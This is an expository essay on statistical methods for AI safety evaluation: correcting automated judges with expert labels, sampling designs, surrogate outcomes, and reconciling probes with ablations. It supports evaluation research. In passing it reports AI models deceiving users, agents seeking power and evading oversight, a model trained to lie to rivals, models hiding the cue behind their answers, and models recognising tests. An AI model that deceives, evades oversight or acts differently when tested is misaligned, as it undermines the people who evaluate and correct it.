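Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model deceives its users. An automated judge can grade 10,000 transcripts in a few hours, but experts only have time for 200. The judge's rate is biased because the judge makes systematic mistakes, and the experts' rate is imprecise because their sample is small. If the experts grade a random sample of the judge's 10,000, the developer can use the difference between the two sets of grades on those 200 transcripts to correct the judge's overall rate. The correction doesn't show which of the other 9,800 transcripts the judge got wrong.

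### The difference estimator

Let f be the judge's grade for a transcript (1 for a flag, 0 for no flag) and Y the experts' grade. The judge grades N transcripts, and experts also grade n of them. The *difference estimator* is

(average of f over all N) + (average of Y − f over the n paired cases).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the 10,000 transcripts. In the random sample of 200, experts flag 8% and the judge flags 13%, so the judge's rate is 5 points too high. The corrected rate is 12% − 5% = 7%. This is lower than the experts' 8% because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of bad transcripts.

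The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

and its square root is the standard error. If the question is only about these 10,000 transcripts and not about future ones, the first term disappears, because the judge has graded them all.

Suppose the judge errs on 14 of the 200 transcripts. It must have raised 12 false alarms and missed 2 real cases, because it overstates the rate by 5 points, or 10 transcripts. Then Var(Y − f) is 14/200 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and Var(f) is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The standard error is 0.0187, compared with 0.0192 for the experts' grades alone. The 10,000 automated grades added about as much precision as 11 more expert grades. Having the judge grade a million transcripts would only lower the standard error to 0.0184, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors.

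In a second case, the judge mislabels only 4 of the 200 transcripts, with two false positives and two false negatives, and both the judge and the experts flag 8%. The standard error falls to 0.0104. Experts working alone would need to grade nearly 700 transcripts to match that.

Even an accurate judge can make the estimate less precise if the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 1% and the judge errs on 2% of transcripts, this correction raises the standard error from about 0.007 to about 0.010.

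### From household surveys to automated judges

Survey statisticians have long combined cheap measurements with costly ones. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* credits Jerzy Neyman with a theory of *double sampling*, in which researchers take a cheap measurement on a large sample and a costly one on part of it. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a related design for surveys that some people don't answer. Researchers mail the survey to everyone in the sample, then interview a subsample of those who don't reply. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Canada used this design when it replaced its compulsory long-form census with a voluntary survey.

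The variance formula also shows how to divide a budget. If a judge's grade costs c_f and an expert's costs c_Y, the most precise split is

n/N = √[Var(Y − f) · c_f / (Var(f) · c_Y)].

If the variances are the same as in the first case and an expert grade costs 1,000 times as much as one from the judge, experts should grade about one transcript in 40, or 250 out of 10,000.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the approach to predictions from machine-learning systems in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They acknowledge that their estimator for an average is the difference estimator from survey sampling. Their method also covers medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the predictions are, as long as the cases with and without costly labels come from the same distribution and the prediction rule doesn't depend on the data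 used to correct it. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing the 200 expert grades therefore needs a fresh sample of expert grades to correct the new judge.

### Giving the judge less weight

The difference estimator makes full use of the judge's grades even when they are poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

(average of Y over n) + λ · [(average of f over N) − (average of f over n)].

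Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

In the first case, the experts and the judge flag the same 14 of the 200 transcripts, so the covariance is 0.07 − 0.08 × 0.13 = 0.0596. Var(f) in the sample is 0.1131, which gives a weight of about 0.52. The estimated rate becomes 7.5%.

A weight of about a half makes sense because only 14 of the judge's 26 flags were right. If the judge flags one percentage point more of the sample than of the whole set, the sample probably contains only about half a point more bad transcripts. The full correction subtracts the whole point, which adds noise.

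| Judge's errors in 200 | Experts alone | Difference estimator | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0192 | 0.0187 | 0.0146 |
| 4 | 0.0192 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 |

With the best weight, the judge that made 14 errors adds as much precision as about 140 extra expert grades, instead of 11. Given enough data to estimate λ well, the weighted version is never less precise than the experts' grades alone, so it is a better default.

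### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge can increase the effective number of expert grades by at most a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. For the judge with 14 errors, ρ² is 0.43 and the limit is 1.74. They also prove that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades by more than half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds at its task.

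In a safety test, where success means behaving safely, the condition is that the judge errs at least as often as the model misbehaves. This easily holds when the model is safe. If a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts and the judge is wrong about 2%, experts still have to grade at least half as many transcripts as they would without the judge. A judge that errs a quarter as often as the model misbehaves can reduce the number of transcripts experts grade by up to a factor of eight.

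In tests on multiple-choice questions, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no answer increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded. The proof assumes that experts grade a uniform random sample, so a better sampling plan can sometimes save more.

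The saving in human labels depends on more than how often the judge and experts agree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with human labels on 200 responses and found 14 disagreements, the same number as in the first case. But people labelled 112 of these responses unsafe, or 56%. If the 200 were a random sample from a very large set, the difference estimator would have a standard error of about 0.018, compared with 0.035 for the human labels alone. It would therefore need almost three-quarters fewer human labels for the same precision. The saving is larger than in the first case because unsafe responses are common here, which makes the rate estimated from human labels alone much less certain.

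### Reusing a judge's error rates on another model

The formula given earlier for an automated judge's effect on attack success rates can be solved for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this approach. If p is the share of cases that the judge flags, q₁ is the share of real cases it recognises and q₀ is the share of harmless ones it passes, the corrected rate is

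(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the first example, q₁ is 14/16 and q₀ is 172/184, so the corrected rate is 6.8%. *SysAdmin* (2026) used these error rates to estimate how often AI agents seek power. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every run for behaviour such as evading oversight, and two human annotators labelled a sample of runs to measure Gemini's mistakes.

With this correction, experts only have to measure the judge's error rates once if those rates stay the same from one model to the next. The difference estimator requires new expert grades for each model's outputs.

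However, a judge's error rates often change. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Dividing by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 in the formula also magnifies any error in the estimates of these rates. When J is 0.2 and the true rate is low, misestimating the judge's false-alarm rate by 2 percentage points moves the corrected rate by about 10 points.

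*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows estimates of this difference, in points, using two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
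| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted difference estimator | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than not correcting it. The 95% confidence intervals also excluded zero, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong winner. Measuring separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. The weighted difference estimator found the right winner but greatly overstated its lead.

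The judges had done badly on Gemma's biology answers, where J was 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Checking J for each model would have exposed the problem. But in mathematics, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and did not differ significantly between models, sharing error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats J as a warning sign, not as proof that sharing error rates is safe. For comparing models, it is better to use separate expert grades for each model with a weighted difference estimator. A very low J is a reason to get more expert grades or a better judge.

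The same concern applies to a claim in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed harm in 13 of its 14 disagreements with people, and the paper concludes that the measured benefit of its training method is, if anything, too small. That conclusion holds if the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from every model. If models trained with the method gave subtler harmful responses that the judge missed more often, the measured benefit could be too large.

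### Choosing which cases experts see

The ordinary correction can fail when experts grade a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. Researchers are often tempted to sample this way because random transcripts are mostly harmless. Suppose experts grade 100 of the 1,200 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 8,800 unflagged ones, and find 54 bad transcripts in the first group and 1 in the second. Experts flagged 27.5% of this sample and the judge flagged 50%, so the ordinary correction is −22.5 points. Adding that to the judge's overall rate of 12% gives an impossible rate of −10.5%.

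The data are still usable if each group counts in proportion to its share of all transcripts:

0.12 × 54% + 0.88 × 1% = 7.4%.

The standard error is 0.0106, compared with 0.0146 from the best weighting of a random sample, for the same amount of expert work. Choosing cases by score can therefore improve an estimate, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the analysis accounts for it. However, the estimate depends heavily on the unflagged group. If experts had found three bad transcripts there instead of one, the estimated rate would have been 9.1%.

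If experts check only the transcripts that the judge flagged, reweighting can't account for the cases the judge missed, because those had no chance of being checked. Zhang and colleagues face a similar problem when their exact measurements come mainly from components with large estimates, and they switch off Guided-AP's error correction in that situation.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reweights its human labels to match the full set of responses. In one group, 94.5% of responses were refusals and 5.5% were substantive answers, so equal numbers of labels from each would have greatly overrepresented the answers. The study also shows why a stronger judge may not be a substitute for people. Human annotators found ten harmful responses that the automated safety judge had confidently missed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

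Some sampling plans change as results come in, for example by sending experts more comparisons between models that still look tied. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume a plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and develops a method for plans that do. Sometimes the raters are also unrepresentative. Guerdan et al. (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine such raters' ratings with ones from a model imitating different kinds of people, and adjust for the biased sampling. Such adjustments generally require a record of whatever made some cases more likely to be rated, so random selection is safer when researchers can arrange it.

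### When the costly labels are wrong

The difference estimator corrects the judge's estimate towards the experts' grades, so it also picks up the experts' mistakes. If the true rate of harmful transcripts is 7%, and experts misread 3% of harmful transcripts and 3% of harmless ones, the corrected rate tends towards 9.6%, because there are many more harmless transcripts to misread. More expert grades would narrow the confidence interval around 9.6% rather than move it towards 7%.

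Having two people grade each case reveals some of this error. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators disagreed on 29 items, and the study used one designated annotator's labels for these. Repeating the calculation with the other annotator's labels would show how much the result depends on that choice. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both annotators make, such as missing a code flaw that only a specialist would notice.

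Random noise in a numerical result is less serious. If the results of a costly experiment such as retraining vary from run to run but are right on average, the noise raises Var(Y − f) and widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

### When changing the proxy doesn't change the outcome

An accurate estimate of the current rate of deception doesn't show what will happen after an intervention. Suppose the developer trains the model until the judge flags fewer transcripts. The model may now deceive less, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the judge misses. The old paired grades can't show which happened, because they come from transcripts produced before the training.

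Medical researchers face this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. Doctors knew that heart-attack patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed by the drugs then received either the drugs or a placebo. In the results reported in 1991, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) as on the placebo (26 of 743).

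A correlation among patients in one group therefore can't establish that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. That takes many randomised trials, each of which measures a treatment's effect on both. Each trial contributes one pair of effects, no matter how many patients it has. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more, the surrogate can help predict a similar new treatment's effect on the outcome.

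The same rule applies to a benchmark or a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to use a benchmark to choose between safety training methods. They should apply a range of methods, measure how much each changes the benchmark score and the success of adaptive attacks, and compare the two changes across methods. Ten thousand transcripts from one training run can give a precise estimate of that run's effect, but they provide only one pair of changes to compare. A new kind of training may also break a relationship that held for all earlier kinds, as a drug that works through a new mechanism can.

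### How medicine measures its own disagreements

Medicine also has a cheap alternative to randomised trials, the observational study, which compares people who happened to receive different treatments. To find out how closely the two agree, the RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance-claims data to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. In its results, published in 2023, the effects in the claims data had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the trials. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the observational estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

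Even when two studies are unbiased and equally precise, the estimate from one falls within the other's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary by chance. The observed rate of two-thirds is therefore less alarming than it would be if perfect methods always agreed.

The researchers also separated the 16 trials they could imitate closely with claims data from the 16 where the treatment, patients or outcome had to differ more. The correlation was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. They made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figure, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from comparing studies with different treatments, patients or outcomes.

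Alignment researchers could measure disagreement in the same way. They would choose a set of costly experiments before seeing any results, have a separate team produce the cheap estimates, and record in advance how closely the two methods address the same question. They would also repeat some of the costly experiments to measure the variation between runs.

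## Deciding what to believe when the two conflict

When a quick estimate and a slower intervention disagree, neither is automatically right. Gradients can miss large effects, and a patch can activate a pathway that the network otherwise never uses. The five steps below are ordered roughly from least work to most, so that nobody spends weeks of computation on a conflict that a clear definition would have resolved.

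### Five steps, in order

Step 1 is to write down both estimands. If they differ, both results may be true, even if they have opposite signs. In Rege's example for the bandit described earlier, an observation has one effect if the researcher replays the later data and the opposite effect if the learner collects new data. The researcher then decides which quantity the claim is about. If the estimands are the same, as they are for attribution patching and activation patching, the conflict may be real and step 2 follows.

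Step 2 is to repeat both measurements and check whether the gap between them exceeds their noise. If the measurements are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For example, if the estimate is 0.8 and the intervention gives 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, the gap of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.28. A gap that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't need an explanation yet.

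The repeats should include refitting anything the researcher trained. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two truth probes that were both perfect on held-out prompts where the model was supposed to be honest. When both were tested on the same set of trials where the model was supposed to lie, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Step 3 is to look for a known failure of the estimation method, since this usually takes less work than a new intervention. Gradients saturate, influence scores may describe a different kind of retraining, and benchmarks may contain only attacks that the developer trained against. A probe's labels can also have two meanings. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those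 prompts could have learned either. For a model trained to deceive rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, which made it look as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but too little data wouldn't normally make a probe almost perfectly wrong. If fixing the estimation method makes it agree with the intervention, it is reasonable to accept the result they now share. If it doesn't, the intervention becomes more suspect.

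Step 4 is to run controls on the intervention, and then a second intervention of a different kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the control matters. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give it. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used this cue. In one model, editing a direction that predicted the cue very well (R² of 0.95) had a clear effect, larger than the effect of editing a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

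Null results also need controls, because the intervention may have removed a poorly estimated direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first estimated a text-image direction in Chameleon-30B from the model's embedding table or from artificial token sequences. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then estimated the direction again from real images that entered the model in the normal way, and removing this new direction from the middle layers harmed navigation 33.2 points more than logic.

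An intervention's result is not good evidence if a control reproduces the effect, or if there was no effect but the edit left the property in place. The second intervention should use a different method from the first, because two ways of deleting a direction can have the same flaw, which a swap would expose.

Step 5 is to narrow the claim to what the evidence still supports. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, using language models as annotators with some human checking. In 47–54% of claims, depending on how they treated conventional phrases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. A typical case is writing that a model "encodes" a property when a probe has shown only that the property is decodable. If two sound interventions still disagree, the question is open.

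### Which evidence settles which claim

Neither method has authority over every kind of claim, so the same conflict can matter for one claim and be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | Evidence that can settle it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor can detect the property | Error rates on new kinds of input, at the threshold in use | An ablation, whatever its result |
| The model produces the behaviour by this mechanism | Controlled interventions of at least two kinds, plus a probe to identify the information | Probe accuracy alone |
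| This change will alter the behaviour | The change itself, tested on the behaviour and on side effects | A correlation between the property and the behaviour |
| The system is safe enough to release | Adaptive attacks with a known chance of finding weaknesses, tied to an estimate of harm | A clean score on fixed prompts, if the harm is rare |

Explaining a mechanism requires both kinds of evidence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately decode the count from the image tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped answers even though probes recovered little about the count. Patching alone couldn't show whether the middle-layer tokens carried the count or some intermediate signal.

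A claim about changing behaviour needs less evidence than a claim about how the model works. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, Joshi and colleagues accept that the direction gives control over refusal, but not that the model itself uses it as a variable. A developer who only wants more refusals doesn't need to show that the model uses the direction.

In safety work, a single genuine jailbreak disproves the claim that no attack works, whatever the benchmark score, though a test that finds no jailbreaks cannot prove that claim. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and separate it from measuring a rate. The same failure can also be evidence that the failure rate is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that one harmful response to 520 prompts is almost seven times as likely if the true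 rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, because a rate of 1% should have produced about five. Certification also needs claims that an attack rate cannot establish. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has to show that the assistant poses no risk of the same kind by another route, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use it.

### What a conflict does to the probabilities

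In this invented example, 5% of a model's components matter for some behaviour. A gradient screen flags 90% of the components that matter and 10% of those that don't. A patching experiment shows an effect for 80% of the components that matter and 5% of those that don't.

Among 100,000 components, 5,000 matter. Of these, 5,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 900 have a positive screen and a null patch. Of the 95,000 that don't matter, 95,000 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 9,025 have the same results. The chance that a component with this pair of results matters is 900/9,925, or about 9.1%. For a negative screen and a positive patch, the counts are 400 and 4,275, so the chance is about 8.6%.

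| Share that matter beforehand | Screen positive, patch null | Screen negative, patch positive | Both positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 31% | 97% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 64% | 99% | 2.3% |

With these error rates, a positive screen multiplies the odds that a head matters by 9 and a null patch divides them by 4.75, so together they slightly less than double the odds. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the starting probability. That probability may be 5% for a head picked at random but 50% for one that earlier studies tied to the same task, and in the second case the head is still more likely than not to matter after both results.

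The calculation also assumes that the two methods err independently, which is doubtful. Redundancy, as in the earlier example of two interchangeable heads, can make both methods miss a component. An odd pair of prompts can give both a false positive. Suppose that patching gives a false positive only for components that the screen has also wrongly flagged. Then the share of unimportant components that test positive twice rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the chance that a component matters after two positive results falls from 88% to 43%. So agreement between similar methods is weaker evidence than the table implies.

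### When a decisive check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the cheap verdict is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and C the cost of a check that would settle the question. Acting without the check has an expected loss of pL. The check costs C and avoids that loss, so it is worth buying when

pL > C.

This calculation assumes that the check never errs and that its result would change what people do. If the check catches only a share s of wrong verdicts, its value drops to spL, and false alarms reduce it further. The calculation also compares the check only with acting on the cheap verdict. If a third option, such as delay, has a lower expected cost than either, it is the best of the three.

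The first case is low-stakes, and its figures are again invented. A researcher mapping a behaviour has a head with a negative screen and a positive patch. The screen suggests that the head doesn't matter, and this conclusion has an 8.6% chance of being wrong. Dropping an important head would waste two days later on, so the expected loss from dropping this one is 0.17 days. A full set of controls would take half a day, so the researcher should drop the head, note the conflict and move on. If the head's irrelevance were the main claim of a paper and a mistake would waste 20 days, the expected loss would be 1.7 days and the controls would be worth running.

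Now suppose a model has passed a fixed safety benchmark, but the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that it has a weakness that would cause $100 million of damage. A red-team campaign costs $500,000 and would find such a weakness 60% of the time. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.02 × $100 million = $1.2 million, so it is worth buying. If it finds nothing, the chance of a serious weakness falls to about 0.8%. A second campaign with the same 60% detection rate would then be worth about $490,000, slightly less than it costs. But the same team would probably miss the same things again, so the money would be better spent on different attackers.

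Under Kaur's rule, a model can be released only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/R, where R is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily. If R is 100 and the odds start out even, a test with no failures has to be 100 times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. When "unsafe" means a harmful response to 1% of prompts and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 independent prompts. When the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half that, it takes 92,097. A fixed benchmark large enough to support a decision about common failures can therefore be far too small for rare ones.

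Using better attackers is a more efficient way to get evidence than adding prompts, provided that they break unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9 when it fails, but one that breaks 90% and 85% multiplies them by only 1.5. Both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed campaign supports the conclusion that a model is acceptable.

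### An accurate probe and a null ablation

In an invented example, users ask a model about drug doses, and some say they are doctors. A probe at layer 14 detects this statement with an AUROC of 0.97. When researchers remove the probe's direction, the share of replies to these users that include a dose falls from 71% to 70%. The probe suggests the model uses the information, but the ablation suggests it doesn't.

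The probe measures whether the statement is decodable, and the ablation measures the effect of removing one direction, so both results can be true. Neither measures whether the model relies on the information at this layer, which is the claim of interest. Deleting the statement from the prompts lowers the share of responses that include a dose to 22%, so the behaviour does depend on the statement somewhere in the model.

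In step 2, the researchers run 1,000 prompts with and without the ablation. The ablation removes the dose from 30 replies and adds it to 20, so the share of replies containing the dose falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.7. Refitted probes score between 0.96 and 0.98. Noise doesn't explain the conflict, because the results rule out a fall anywhere near 49 points.

*Step 3.* In the probe's training data, people who said they were doctors also used more medical terms. On new prompts that balance vocabulary between doctors and non-doctors, the probe's AUROC is still 0.94. If it had dropped to 0.5, the researchers would have concluded that the probe was detecting vocabulary, which would have resolved the conflict.

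*Step 4.* The researchers train a fresh probe on the ablated activations, and it scores 0.97. The ablation didn't remove the information, so the null result doesn't show that the model can do without that information. They then keep training probes and removing each one's direction until a fresh probe scores close to chance, which takes 20 directions.

| Change | Replies that include a dose |
|---|---|
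| None | 71% |
| Remove the probe's direction | 70% |
| Remove all 20 directions | 38% |
| Remove 20 random directions | 70% |
| Remove 20 directions fitted to shuffled labels | 67% |
| Delete the statement from the prompt | 22% |

A second kind of intervention copies the layer's activations along the 20 directions from prompts where the user claims to be a doctor into otherwise identical prompts without that claim. This raises the share of responses that give a dose from 22% to 49%. Copying from prompts where the user claims to be a lawyer raises it only to 24%.

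*Step 5.* The results still support the claim that, on prompts like these, information at layer 14 about whether the user claims to be a doctor helps determine whether the model gives a dose. Removing that information has an effect about 29 points larger than the shuffled-label control. The results don't show that the model uses the original probe's direction, or that layer 14 is the only place where the information matters.

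This reversal can happen when a network stores y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a fresh probe and later layers can still read the second copy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found the reversal in small networks of five types trained on two tasks, tracking whether a string has had an odd number of ones and tracking a series of reorderings. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions found by repeated probing destroyed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 3.9%. Random directions are a weaker control than scrambled labels, as Eftekharizadeh's result shows, so some of the damage may not be specific to the property, though the contrast is very large.

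A null result can also remain valid after a check with a fresh probe. In one of Jiang's training runs, removing 23 directions left a fresh probe with 51.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the network still solved the task. The same result in the doctor example would have justified concluding that the model doesn't need the information to be linearly readable at that layer.

### Published protocols, and the missing error rates

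Existing protocols cover parts of this procedure. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues includes the estimand, the kind of evidence the method gives and the kind the claim needs, the alternatives left open, the robustness tests and the scope. It closely matches steps 1 and 5 but has no step for resolving a conflict between two results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers with causal claims to list their assumptions, test or stress the core ones, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. One assumption they list is that an ablation removes the whole concept, which failed in the doctor example.

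Eftekharizadeh's standard is stricter because it fixes every control and decision rule before anyone looks at the test data, and it treats a failed control as meaning the effect is "not established", rather than as proof that the effect is absent. The five steps are more open to abuse, because a researcher who dislikes a result can keep adding interventions until one contradicts it. Researchers can guard against this by writing down each new test, and the result that would settle the question, before running it, using fresh prompts, and applying the same controls whichever side the evidence currently favors.

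Other protocols use the costly method only where a cheap check suggests it is needed. The Screen-Flag-Fix workflow of Zhang and Wang corrects only the gradient estimates that look unreliable. For dangerous capabilities, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) passes on advice to run benchmarks first and bring in expert red-teamers only if the score suggests that the model could be seriously misused. Both save work, but neither checks the cases that the cheap method clears. Testing a small random sample of them would show how often the cheap method clears a case wrongly.

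The main objection to the arithmetic above is that researchers seldom know the error rates it needs. Kaur notes that measuring a red team's chance of finding a weakness requires a positive control, a model known to have a weakness. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish how often their red teams find the weakness. The rate of successful attacks on acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

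A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. The check is worth running when p, the chance that the head matters, is greater than C/L, which is 25% for the exploratory head. If the false-positive rate of patching were anywhere between 2% and 10% instead of exactly 5%, p would be between 4% and 19%, and the researcher would still drop the head. If the rate were 1%, p would be 32%, and the researcher would run the check. The researcher therefore only needs to judge whether a rate that low is plausible.

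This reply is weakest for release decisions. When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold for p is so low that the available data can't establish that the risk is below it. A positive control may also be easier to break than the real model, particularly if the real model recognises tests. In these cases the formula gives a reason to keep testing or to limit access, but its input probability is mostly judgement.

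### What a paper should report

A paper that uses a cheap estimate, an intervention or both should report:

- The estimand of each measurement in one sentence, and whether the claim is about detection, mechanism, changing behaviour or safety.
- Both results for every case measured both ways, with the rule for choosing those cases.
- How much each result varies when the researchers repeat it, including any refitting.
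- The unit behind every count. Kaur points out that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each, so nobody can recover the rate per response, which is what users face.
- The size of each edit, how much of the target property a fresh probe can still read afterwards, and the results for random and scrambled-label controls.
- How often the intervention or the red team finds an effect that is known to be there, and how often it reports one where there is none.
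- Which tests and decision rules the researchers fixed in advance, and which they added after seeing the conflict.
- Every disagreement that remains, with the models, prompts and layers to which the claim applies.

Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on causal assumptions in 30 interpretability papers and found none. They read only the abstract and basic details of most, so some may discuss their assumptions in the body of the paper. But a reader deciding how far to trust a causal claim needs to be able to find its assumptions easily.
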